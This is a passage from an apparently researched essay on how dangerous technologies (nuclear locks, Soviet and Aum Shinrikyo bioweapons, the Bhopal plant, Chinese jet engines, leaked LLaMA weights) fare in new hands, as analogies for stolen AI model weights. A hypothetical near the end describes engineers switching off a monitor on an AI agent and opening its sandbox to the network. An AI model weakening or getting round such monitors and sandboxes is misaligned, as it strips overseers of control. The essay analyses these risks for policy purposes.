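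Britain fits Sagan's theory better. The Royal Air Force's bombs had no electronic locks, and in a 2007 headline BBC Newsnight said that "bike locks" had protected British weapons. The armed forces successfully resisted PALs, and submarine crews can still launch without a code from London. Each prime minister writes a letter for the submarine commanders to open if they lose contact with the government. Britain kept these arrangements after the Soviet Union collapsed, so Arceneaux and Feaver could not explain them by present threats. They suggest that military influence and bureaucratic habit explain them. But no British crew has launched a weapon without orders, so weak physical controls can coexist with reliable discipline.

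Feaver's expectation that control would vary with circumstances has held up well, though some pressures mattered less than he might have expected. The threat of nuclear attack explains little, because China and India both kept tight central control despite having nuclear-armed rivals. The threat of conventional invasion seems to matter more. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all faced it and chose to let commanders use weapons in peacetime or early in a crisis. Domestic politics matters too. India and China deliberately kept their armed forces out of nuclear decisions, but South Africa and Israel kept control with civilians even though their militaries were influential.

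Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and the evidence may be partly circular. Vipin Narang, in the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, notes that outsiders have inferred many states' command systems from their nuclear strategies. If so, a match between the two is weak evidence that strategy shapes command systems. Secrecy also hides failures. Researchers knew little about American and Soviet command systems for the first three decades of the nuclear age, and newer states may have had accidents that nobody has disclosed.

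Still, several new owners seem to have achieved tight control by simple means, such as keeping few weapons and storing their parts in different buildings. These methods need little outside expertise, but they suit an owner who does not expect to use the weapons quickly. A holder of model weights could likewise take the precaution of running an agent on machines with no network connection, but this would not work for a criminal who wanted the agent to break into other people's computers.

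### What the United States shared with other nuclear states

A new owner could avoid some mistakes by learning from another country's experience, if that country is willing to teach. Klyman and Piliero (2024) write in *AI and the A-bomb* that the Americans shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union. They give no date and cite no document, and they don't make clear whether the Americans supplied designs or only explained the idea. The idea may have been enough for Soviet engineers, since they already knew how to build the weapons the locks would go into.

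Cooperation after the Cold War is better documented. American weapons scientists worked with Chinese counterparts from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005, mainly on storing and monitoring nuclear material and preventing theft. They agreed on security rules in advance and focused on general techniques and procedures, which made it easier to avoid revealing weapon designs. The experts on both sides already ran nuclear arsenals, so these exchanges provide little evidence about whether a beginner could learn as quickly. China's weapons probably have locks today, but Arceneaux and Feaver could not say whether these came from Chinese engineers or from Russian help.

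Helping Pakistan was more delicate because it had acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from helping any other country make or acquire such weapons. The United States had previously refused to help new nuclear states make their arsenals safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the danger that terrorists might steal a Pakistani weapon outweighed some of the objections to helping.

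*Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts the American contribution since then at roughly $100 million in training and equipment, about 1 percent of all American aid to Pakistan over the same period. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the secret programme reportedly supplied intrusion detectors, identification systems, fencing, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, among other things. All of this can help people guard a site even if they know nothing about the weapons inside.

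Locks inside the weapons were more sensitive. Rumours surfaced in 2003 that the United States had given Pakistan these locks, known as PALs, but Pakistan denied this and said it had developed its own. American law and Pakistani sensitivities limited the cooperation. In November 2007, after The New York Times described the programme, Pakistan's Foreign Office called the report distorted and exaggerated. It said that Pakistan was learning from other countries' best practices and that its "red lines" had always been clear (Dawn, *N-weapons security report distorted*, 2007). Pakistan had reason to draw such lines, because foreigners who inspected its storage sites or fitted its locks could learn where the weapons were and how to disable them.

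These limits also make it hard to judge how much the help achieved. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, Kerr and Nikitin's repeatedly updated report for the US Congress, quotes a 2008 speech in which Admiral Michael Mullen, then the most senior American military officer, said that Pakistan's weapons were secure "to the best of my ability to understand it". A later edition still warned of a radical takeover of the country or of sympathisers passing on nuclear technology, according to The Hindu's *Pakistan nuclear safeguards a worry, says U.S. report*. By 2016, Kerr and Nikitin estimated that Pakistan had 110 to 130 warheads and was deploying new types. American fences and detectors may have reduced the risk of theft, but they did not reduce the risk that commanders would get control of these weapons early in a war with India.

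### Safer weapons may be easier to use

Better controls can encourage an owner to take risks it would otherwise avoid, as happened with American weapons in Europe. According to the entry at doc.surf, PALs allowed the United States to spread its warheads more widely, since it could keep control of weapons far from its own commanders. This made the arsenal harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but it also put more nuclear weapons in places where an accident could happen or an enemy could capture them.

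A new nuclear state with reliable locks could make the same choice. It might keep its warheads assembled and close to the front, rather than in pieces, because it was confident that nobody could fire them without a code. Each weapon would be less likely to be launched without authorisation, but the state could launch deliberately more quickly, and more weapons would be exposed to accidents. States also make their weapons readier to use without foreign help. Christopher Clary, in another chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, observes that many states began with disassembled weapons and later decided that readiness was worth the loss of safety.

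Helping new owners secure their nuclear weapons might also reward countries for acquiring them. If governments expect Washington's help, building an arsenal becomes slightly less costly and less dangerous. This objection seems weak for fences and detectors, since no country would build a bomb to get them. It is stronger for locks and command systems, which add to the weapons' military value. In any case, Washington had put other interests ahead of non-proliferation before. Waltz pointed out that after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States proposed military aid to Pakistan even though Pakistan would not promise to refrain from nuclear tests.

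So the case for sharing is strongest for equipment that protects against theft without making a weapon much more usable. Equipment for guarding storage sites fits that description better than locks on the weapons do. But locks can protect against unauthorized use by the people assigned to hold the weapon, which guards cannot do.

Jason Matheny, a former American deputy national security adviser quoted by Klyman and Piliero, has called for a "permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. An AI agent would need more than a lock against unauthorised users because, unlike a bomb, it can take actions that nobody ordered. The new owner would also have to want the protection. The Soviet government had good reason to stop its officers from starting a war, and a state that stole a model might want to stop the model from disobeying. But someone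 who obtained the weights to attack others would try to remove any lock that prevented the attack.

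## Biological weapons: Soviet production transfers and Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons programmes are a better test of how much know-how matters than nuclear programmes. The long wait for fissile material makes it hard to tell how much time nuclear programmes lost through lack of skill. Biological weapons programmes face no comparable wait, because the organisms occur in nature and drug companies use much of the same equipment. A programme can therefore get all the materials and equipment it needs and still fail for lack of know-how.

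Much of the evidence comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies weapons programmes. She and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons staff, including scientists, technicians and managers. She argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) that a programme can gather the right information and expertise and still fail because of how it organises and manages its work. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same title by examining five programmes.

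### Why Soviet sites needed people as well as documents

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme. The programme included five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of scholars' reviews of one book, Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) describe long delays, repeated failures and high costs when the Soviet Union or the United States moved development or production to a new place or team. These problems arose in Soviet transfers even though the sender and the receiver both belonged to a state that wanted the transfer to succeed, which gave them more help than a spy or thief can expect.

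One transfer moved anthrax work from Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The Stepnogorsk plant, which dated from 1982, was meant to test production methods that other laboratories had developed and write the technical documents for them. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”*, core specialists and equipment moved there from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and other staff came from a military site at Kirov. The effort had succeeded by 1988. NTI doesn't say how many people moved, but managers who expected the documents to be enough would have had little reason to move their core specialists. They may also have wanted to get production out of Sverdlovsk because of an accident in 1979.

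*Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) found that the military and nominally civilian branches of the Soviet system routinely exchanged both technologies and personnel. Kathleen Vogel, who studied a former production site in Kazakhstan, argued in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that money, recipes, equipment and buildings are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon, because part of the skill lies in the accumulated experience of the people who made it.

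A second Soviet case shows more clearly how long the learning takes. In the 1970s the government set up an institute called Vector and staffed it with accomplished virologists from Novosibirsk who had never worked on weapons. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said they needed about five years to learn the work, even though weapons scientists from another site trained them. The Americans had no experienced site to learn from. Former American scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough to use them as weapons.

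Documents also leave out much of ordinary biology. Eden and colleagues cite a controversial bird flu study that took ten years to prepare and four more to carry out, but whose published article ran to eight pages. In another case, a Belgian researcher spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning a single step that universities routinely teach. He succeeded there but not in his home laboratory, apparently because conditions in the two differed in ways nobody had measured.

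Some of the missing knowledge also belonged to teams. In a large programme, each specialist understands one part of the work, and the group can do things that no member could fully explain. Hiring one expert may therefore transfer little. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, to keep them from going to Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes the payments were keeping together the teams whose shared skills were most dangerous.

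Some of the Soviet delays were due to secrecy and surveillance rather than a lack of tacit knowledge. Nolan (2016), in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, another review of the book, describes scientists who could hardly talk to colleagues in their own laboratories, let alone at other sites. KGB officers watched them, and some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their programmes. Results improved when the government relaxed the rules on communication. A more open programme with the same documents might have moved faster, so the Soviet record probably makes the knowledge look harder to pass on than it was.

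The political scientist Jacques Hymans raised a different objection in the roundtable, that the book never defines success. The Soviet programme disappointed its sponsors by a military standard, which requires a weapon to have predictable effects and spare the user's own troops. But according to a Soviet defector, it made hundreds of tons of anthrax. Hymans noted that a weapon meant only to kill large numbers of people may be easier to make than one that an army would accept. If so, the barriers that frustrated generals would be less of an obstacle to someone who did not care whom the weapon killed.

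### Aum Shinrikyo had money but lacked the right skills

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill large numbers of people and had no military standards to meet. It still failed to produce a working biological weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book sets its effort beside four state programmes:

| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Weapons using several known agents, but work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
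| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal using about six agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Bombs that would have destroyed most of their contents |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The table supports the general claim that these weapons are hard to make, but the programmes had different aims. Hymans pointed out that South Africa's leaders had mainly asked for assassination weapons and had received them.

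Aum's money could not make up for its staff's lack of expertise. The head of the biological programme had some training in biology, but in a field that did not help with the agents the cult chose, and most of the other staff had no relevant background. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees this as typical of secret programmes, whose leaders value loyalty above competence because a disloyal expert could expose them. Iraq replaced capable scientists with people loyal to the government, and South Africa once put a dentist in charge of a weapons facility.

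Other problems made Aum's shortage of skill worse. The cult punished failure harshly, which encouraged its members to report false results. It also moved its work from Tokyo to the area around Mount Fuji for fear of discovery, and lost some of its know-how as a result, as the superpowers had when they moved production. Groups that fail with one organism also tend to switch to another in the hope that it will be easier. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that this usually sets them back, because experience with one organism is of little use with the next.

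The same cult killed eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, secrecy and fear of punishment, so bad management cannot fully explain why the biological one failed. The chemical programme probably also did better because Aum's leading chemist had a graduate degree suited to the task, and because chemicals are more stable than living organisms, which are sensitive to their surroundings and can change while people work with them.

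Even the chemical programme fell far short of its goals. The cult built a plant to make sarin in large quantities but never got it working properly, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure. Partial skill was enough to kill people, but not on the scale the cult had planned. Someone who obtains model weights may likewise be dangerous long before they can use the model as well as its developer can.

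According to Eden and colleagues, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, explained the biological failure by speculating that American warnings about how easily terrorists could make such weapons were meant to trick them into trying. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, wondered half seriously whether governments should let such groups keep wasting their effort.

### Sverdlovsk: experienced staff lose control of their product

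Aum's attempts to make biological weapons failed, so it had little to contain. The Soviet programme succeeded in producing anthrax, and in April 1979 spores leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk. The wind carried them over part of the city and the nearby countryside. Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens* attributes the leak to a faulty filter and puts the number of deaths at nearly 70. Dawn reports at least 64 deaths and perhaps dozens more.

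The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for the outbreak, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, initially doubted the American accusation that a weapons site was responsible. According to records at the National Security Archive, he doubted it because much of the intelligence was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and because an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. In 1992 Meselson led a team that interviewed local doctors, visited cemeteries and examined autopsy specimens. The team's 1994 study in *Science* identified the day of the release and traced the outbreak to the military site, known as Compound 19. Meselson called this "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

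The people at Compound 19 had some of the most relevant experience in the world, and they still failed to contain what they made. The failure more likely came from poor maintenance and supervision than from the lack of some rare or unwritten skill, since everyone at such a site would have known that the filters had to work. A recipient who got all of the programme's scientific knowledge, and even its best scientists, would still have needed dependable routines for maintenance and supervision.

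Hymans estimated that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. But according to the book, the Soviet Union began large-scale tests of its anthrax weapon only in the late 1980s. The programme could therefore have caused a catastrophe by accident years before it had reliable control or a weapon that satisfied the army.

Containment also remained a problem after the experts had gone. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern* reported that in 2001 an American team preparing to dismantle the disused plant at Stepnogorsk found live anthrax spores in a pipe. The team members had protective clothing and vaccinations, which someone who took over the building without knowing its history might have lacked.

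### The dispute over AI and laboratory skill

Biologists and security researchers disagree about how much of this history still applies. In a 2014 article summarised by Eden and colleagues, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued that policymakers exaggerate the threat from new biotechnology because they overlook the social and technical difficulty of making a weapon. Vogel similarly criticised assessments that count materials and equipment but ignore the people who must use them. *Bioweapons proliferation*, which also examines a Kazakh facility, warns that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are too imprecise for judging specific threats.

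Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, argue in a 2025 paper that people should stop presuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they divide this knowledge into separate abilities and argue that an AI model could put guidance on many of them into words. They concluded from their own exchanges with models that the leading ones of late 2024 could already give meaningful help. They also think that developers' safety tests understate the risk, partly because the tests are based on the assumption that tacit knowledge is a barrier.

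Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people cannot easily articulate, so it stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, following Collins, distinguishes skills that people could explain but normally pass on in person from skills that nobody can put into words. As in nuclear work, a model trained on text should help more with the first kind than with the second. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much laboratory skill people could explain if they tried, and examples of missing know-how cannot resolve that question.

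Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training. He learned from the internet, kept detailed notes and worked through unexpected problems alone. Brent and McKelvey argue that building the bomb was more complex than much of the laboratory work done with animal viruses. The case shows that a persistent amateur can teach himself difficult practical work from written sources. But Breivik worked with chemicals, and Aum killed people with a chemical weapon while failing completely with biological ones. Breivik's case is also a single success, and an unknown number of people may have tried something similar and given up.

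Laboratory trials with novices are better evidence than history or written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared beginners with and without access to large language models on a series of practical laboratory tasks. On one task, the group with the models needed less time and fewer attempts to succeed. But overall, the researchers concluded that high scores on written biology tests may overstate how much models help people in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done as well as read about it.

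The researchers who ran the trial suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask a useful follow-up question. This would explain why other researchers have reported that AI speeds up the work of trained scientists. If so, current models may do more for people who are already close to being able to make a weapon than for complete beginners like most of Aum's staff. The trial tested models from mid-2025. Newer ones are considerably more capable, so the result is a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve with a model released in late 2026.

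Developers have become less confident as well. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The statement was about the limits of Anthropic's tests and did not mean that the company had seen the model provide such help. Zhang argues that developers should specify in advance which kind of attacker a test represents. The Soviet and Japanese cases support this, since experienced virologists with trainers would need very different help from a model than untrained cult members would. Specifying the attacker is more pressing for models that anyone can download, and OpenAI's open-weight model scored close to one of its leading closed models on a test of practical biology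 knowledge.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley remains sceptical of predictions about AI that ignore the user. In the Hear This Idea interview, she recalled that Libya and Iraq had acquired centrifuges to enrich uranium, but that much of this equipment was later found still in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it and some parts were missing. She made the same point about a company whose drug-design software had listed tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons. The company had made none of them, so nobody knew how many could be produced. Asked about an assistant that could look at living cells and judge whether they were healthy, she doubted that a machine could capture that skill.

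Model weights differ from those centrifuges because the files can arrive complete, many people already know how to run them, and the new owner can use the model to learn much of what they don't understand. But someone who wants to use a model to make a biological weapon must get it running properly and then carry out its advice with their own hands and equipment. Skill with computers helps only with the first step. A criminal who wants to use the model to write software or break into networks doesn't face the second step, because the model can do that work itself.

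## Industrial technology: the Bhopal plant and copied jet engines

Some factories are a closer parallel to a file of weights than most weapons programmes are, because companies often hand a working process to people who did not develop it. A pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, used a process from the American chemical company Union Carbide, and it produced what its owners wanted. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic ingredient of the pesticide, escaped over the city. Estimates of the immediate deaths range from the Indian government's 2,000 to local activists' 10,000 (Peterson, 2008, *Bhopal Plant Disaster*). Another 200,000 to 300,000 people were injured. China had a different problem when it tried to copy advanced fighter aircraft. It obtained a great deal of foreign technology and data but struggled for years to make an engine as good as the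 American ones.

### What Union Carbide passed to its subsidiary

The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American parent company held 50.9 percent of the shares. In 1973 the two companies signed agreements on design transfer and technical services. *In re Union Carbide Corporation Gas Plant Disaster* (Keenan, 1986), an American judge's ruling on where to hear the victims' claims, describes how they divided the work. The parent supplied the process designs, the general plan of the plant. The subsidiary had to "detail design, erect and commission the plant". A former manager of the subsidiary swore that detailed design takes about 80 percent of the working hours in any such project. About 55 to 60 engineers at a Bombay firm did this work, and 10 to 15 of the subsidiary's engineers checked it.

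The Indian government wanted Indians to master the technology, so, Peterson explains, it made foreign companies share ownership of their Indian subsidiaries and train Indians in every part of the business. The first managers and supervisors of the MIC unit trained at Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia in 1981 and 1982. An American, Warren Woomer, managed the Bhopal plant until 1982. The subsidiary had designs, manuals, trained staff and an experienced manager. Its parent company also stood to profit if the plant did well.

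Running the parent's process also proved easier than developing a new one. The subsidiary's chemists had developed their own process for making alpha-naphthol, another ingredient of the pesticide. The unit they built for it failed soon after its completion in 1978. The company spent another $2 million rebuilding it, but it failed again in 1981, so the plant had to import alpha-naphthol from Union Carbide. But the same plant made about 62 tons of MIC by the parent's process in October 1984.

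### How the plant kept producing while it became less safe

Indian farmers began switching to cheaper pesticides after 1977. The plant made a modest profit in 1981 but lost money after that, and by the autumn of 1984 it was running at about a fifth of its capacity. The staff who had trained in West Virginia left for better jobs, and less skilled people replaced them. Union Carbide recommended three supervisors and twelve workers for each shift in the MIC unit, but the subsidiary cut this to one supervisor and six workers. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014) describes "savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training" under a savings programme in 1983.

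Some of the danger came from repairs that worked, and *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) traces one series of them through Union Carbide's own investigations. Rust turns MIC into a solid that clogs pipes and keeps valves from closing properly, so the parent company's standards required stainless steel. To save money, the subsidiary's engineers used ordinary carbon steel for the pipes that carried vapour away from the storage tanks. They had reason to think this was acceptable, because the nitrogen that flowed constantly through the pipes to prevent fires also kept out the moist air that causes rust.

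Then the pumps that moved MIC from the tanks to the pesticide unit proved unreliable. Staff found they could move the liquid without pumps by raising the nitrogen pressure in a tank from 2 to at least 14 pounds per square inch. But to build up that pressure they had to close the tank's vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen that protected the pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged, so workers began flushing them with water, which nobody had needed to do before. Water can start a runaway reaction in MIC.

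These changes looked good when judged by the plant's output, and only someone who knew why the engineers had accepted carbon steel could see what was wrong with no longer using the pumps. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research, which investigated the disaster for the government, concluded in 1985 that staff had come to accept clogged pipes and water washing as routine, did not appreciate the danger of letting water in, and had left tank 610 without nitrogen pressure for six weeks.

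The plant could make just as much pesticide without its emergency equipment. In June 1984 the subsidiary shut down the refrigeration that cooled the MIC, and it later sent the coolant to other plants. Union Carbide's investigators, quoted in *UCC's Report*, found that tank 610 had been at 15 to 20°C instead of about 0°C, which left less time to respond once a reaction began. Workers had shut down the flare tower, which burned off escaping gas, to replace a corroded pipe. Tank 610 was over 80 percent full, although it was designed to be kept less than half full.

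The subsidiary had safety procedures on paper. Keenan summarises statements by Woomer and Union Carbide's lawyer that each unit had to check its safety equipment every week and that safety committees met every month. Yet the refrigeration stayed off for five months, too long for the managers to have overlooked it, so they probably knew and thought the risk acceptable. Macleod writes that they underestimated the danger of the stored chemicals once MIC production had stopped.

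On the night of the leak, the control room gauge for tank 610 rose from 2 to 25 pounds per square inch by 11 p.m. The operators were not alarmed because this was within the range they were used to. They had worked with raised nitrogen pressure, which may have made such readings seem more ordinary. By 12:30 a.m. the gauge read 55. An operator tried to start the scrubber, which neutralises gas with caustic soda, but no soda flowed. Workers sprayed water at the escaping gas, but the spray could not reach the top of the vent stack. Gas escaped for about two hours.

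Lack of money and lack of know-how are hard to separate here. The subsidiary knew how many workers the parent recommended and how cold the tanks should be, so more training alone would not have restored the staff or the refrigeration. But money does not explain why workers flushed the pipes without inserting a metal plate to keep water out of the tanks. In the generally accepted account, a worker reported that the water was not draining properly, and an operations supervisor told him to carry on, though a maintenance supervisor might have recognised the danger.

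### What the parent company knew

In March 1985 Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said that the company left most safety matters to its subsidiaries and had not known of the problems at Bhopal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls 'Deliberate' Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. But headquarters had known of earlier problems there. It received reports on a gas leak that killed a maintenance worker at the plant in December 1981. In May 1982 three of the company's American employees inspected the plant and warned of possible "serious personnel exposure". *Bhopal Lives* reports that they found 61 problems, 30 of them major. Union Carbide replied that the subsidiary had asked for the inspection and that the subsidiary's managers alone were responsible for acting on the findings. The inspection was two years before the refrigeration was shut off, so it does not show that headquarters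 knew how bad conditions were by 1984.

*Rethinking Bhopal*, published on a campaign group's website, describes a later warning about the process itself, in a safety survey that Union Carbide's management received on 11 September 1984. The survey covered the MIC unit in West Virginia and warned that a leak of cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the storage tanks. Less than three months later, water caused such a reaction at Bhopal. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian government's scientific investigation, said that the safety manuals found at Bhopal did not mention the danger of water reacting with stored MIC. If he is right, a sentence in a manual could have passed on the missing knowledge, so it was not tacit.

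The parent company had not fully mastered the process either. Peterson notes a series of smaller gas leaks at the West Virginia plant in 1985. Even a subsidiary that had followed every American practice would have copied some of the parent's mistakes.

### Sabotage or accident

Nearly everyone who has studied the disaster agrees that water got into tank 610 and set off the reaction. Union Carbide came to blame sabotage. In March 1985 Anderson said only that a deliberate act was possible, but by December he called it "the only plausible explanation". The company reasoned that the reaction needed 120 to 240 gallons of water, too much to have entered a sealed tank by accident. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little, in a study Union Carbide commissioned, argued that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose directly to the tank. Macleod calls the evidence circumstantial: unhappy staff, a missing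 pressure gauge, a hose left running, apparently altered logs and a commotion during a tea break. Everyone on shift that night disputed the theory.

Varadarajan rejected the sabotage theory too. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*, that a little water and a trace of iron could start the reaction. He also asked why a saboteur would know more about the danger of water than the company's own engineers. But someone who wanted only to spoil a batch of chemicals would not have needed to know that adding water would cause a disaster.

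The Indian government's investigators thought that water from the pipe washing had flowed back into the tank. Critics argue that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves would have blocked the flow, and that the connecting pipe was dry when investigators drilled into it two months later. Macleod answers that nobody knows which valves were open that night, and that the heat and pressure of the reaction could have cleared the pipe. A worker might instead have mistaken a water hose for a nitrogen hose and connected it, although the lines had different colours and fittings. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019), an engineering journal, calls pipe washing the most widely accepted explanation but says that certainty is impossible.

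The research director of Union Carbide's subsidiary in Bhopal said that the government wanted to show a fault in the design and the company wanted to show that the design was perfect. Sabotage could explain how the reaction started, but not why so few safeguards were working. The refrigeration, flare and scrubber were there to limit the damage when something went wrong in a tank, and Union Carbide admitted that the refrigeration, the flare and an alarm were not working.

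### Who was responsible for the design

India accused Union Carbide of "major design shortcuts", particularly leaving out safety features that the West Virginia plant had. The company has always replied that its subsidiary did the detailed design, and in a 2010 statement published by NDTV, it said that the Indian government had required this. Bloch and Vaughen attribute the choice of carbon steel to the subsidiary's engineers and find that it broke the parent's standards, which supports the company's position.

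Documents that came to light in 2002 support the critics. ETUI-REHS, a European trade union research body, describes a 1972 memo in which the American headquarters planned either to do all the design work or to approve designs made elsewhere. It adds that the American plant had a backup scrubber that Bhopal lacked. Headquarters may not have followed the 1972 plan. The subsidiary's former manager swore that American engineers never approved the detailed drawings and did not hear of changes to them.

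No court has settled the matter. Keenan thought the company had rebutted the plaintiffs' account of the design work "with notable success", but he was deciding only where the evidence was located and expressly made no finding on liability. In 2012 he ruled for Union Carbide in a separate case about pollution around the site. In 2010, more than 25 years after the leak, an Indian court convicted eight former executives of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

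### Why China could not simply copy an American fighter

At Bhopal the recipients got a plant running but failed to keep it safe. China's aircraft industry had trouble at the earlier stage of getting the technology to work, because it was trying to build its own version of technology it had studied from outside. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers can no longer catch up cheaply on the most advanced weapons by using the leaders' research, although scholars had long assumed they could.

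*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* attributes the difficulty of copying a modern fighter to its complexity. The aircraft has far more parts than older weapons, and they depend on one another in ways that designers cannot fully predict. A small error in one part can spoil the performance of the whole. To find and correct such errors, a country needs specialised factories, suppliers and test facilities, and teams with long experience of similar machines. Stolen files contain the designers' solutions but not this industrial base. The paper compares China's work on stealth fighters with the naval race between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915, when warships were simpler and a rival could match a new design much more easily.

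Jet engines are the clearest example, because an engine that looks right and usually runs may still be unfit for service. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli pointed to the tiny tolerances that engine parts require and to a Chinese engine that exploded in ground tests. They argued in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. If that were the chance on each flight, an air force making 10,000 flights a year could expect about ten engine failures.

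China's earlier fighters fit this account. INSS's *Buy, Build, or Steal*, written when China's J-20 stealth fighter was still a prototype, describes the J-10 and J-11B as capable aircraft that still flew with imported Russian engines. China had developed the J-10 with Israeli help and the J-11B by co-producing and reverse-engineering a Russian fighter. According to ISIC's *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (2021), the J-20 also began with Russian engines. Newer J-20s may have had a comparable Chinese engine, but either engine was probably too weak for such a heavy aircraft. ISIC expected a stronger Chinese engine, the WS-15, to enter service in about 2025.

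The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argued that the delay also came from export controls and intellectual property law, which keep China from the industrial tools it would need. It added that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which countries often obtain advanced technology with the seller's help. The objection about legal barriers is serious because China faced them and complexity at the same time, and how much each contributed cannot be determined from its record alone. But the two explanations are compatible, because export controls do more damage when the technology a country wants to copy depends on many specialised machines and suppliers.

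Whether China's copying succeeded also depends on the standard used. ISIC thought the J-20 would be a formidable challenge to the United States and its allies despite its weak engines, so China did not need to equal the best American aircraft to gain a great deal. ISIC's assessment is five years old, and Chinese engines may well be better now. But Gilli and Gilli's argument is about how long copying takes and how much of the work a copier must repeat, so better engines would count against it only if stolen data had saved China most of that work.

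### Running, building and keeping safe

China could fly good fighters with Russian engines long before it could make equally good engines. The Bhopal staff could make MIC by a process they could not have developed. Weights arrive finished, as the Russian engines did, so China's difficulties in making its own engines are more relevant to a country that steals an AI company's training methods than to one that steals a trained model.

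Bhopal is the better guide to what happens after the holder gets the model running. The safeguards around a model can deteriorate even though the weights don't. Suppose a company runs a copied model as an agent in a sandbox, with a second program monitoring it for unsafe actions. The monitor slows the agent down, so an engineer turns it off for routine jobs. The sandbox blocks a useful tool, so another engineer opens a network connection. Each change gets more work out of the agent, but the second engineer may not know that the sandbox was considered safe enough only because the monitor was on.

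The company would see the extra work immediately, but it might not see the added risk until the agent did something harmful. It could look for that risk by testing its monitor and sandbox, as a chemical plant can test its alarms and scrubbers. Such testing requires staff who know what each protection is for, and managers who will stop profitable work when a test fails.

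## Running a downloaded model: LLaMA, gpt-oss and Kimi K2

A company has to get a copied model working before it can let the safeguards around it decay. Several cases since 2023 show how much know-how that takes. Outsiders had Meta's leaked LLaMA model running within a day or so. Exam results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss varied widely between the companies that hosted it. An engineer who ran the Chinese model Kimi K2 on widely used software at first got 218 usable results, compared with 1,286 from the developer's own service.

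### LLaMA ran within a day and ran well within a week

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in several sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). Meta sent download links only to researchers it had approved, although The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* cited Reddit comments that the company asked applicants few questions. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop.

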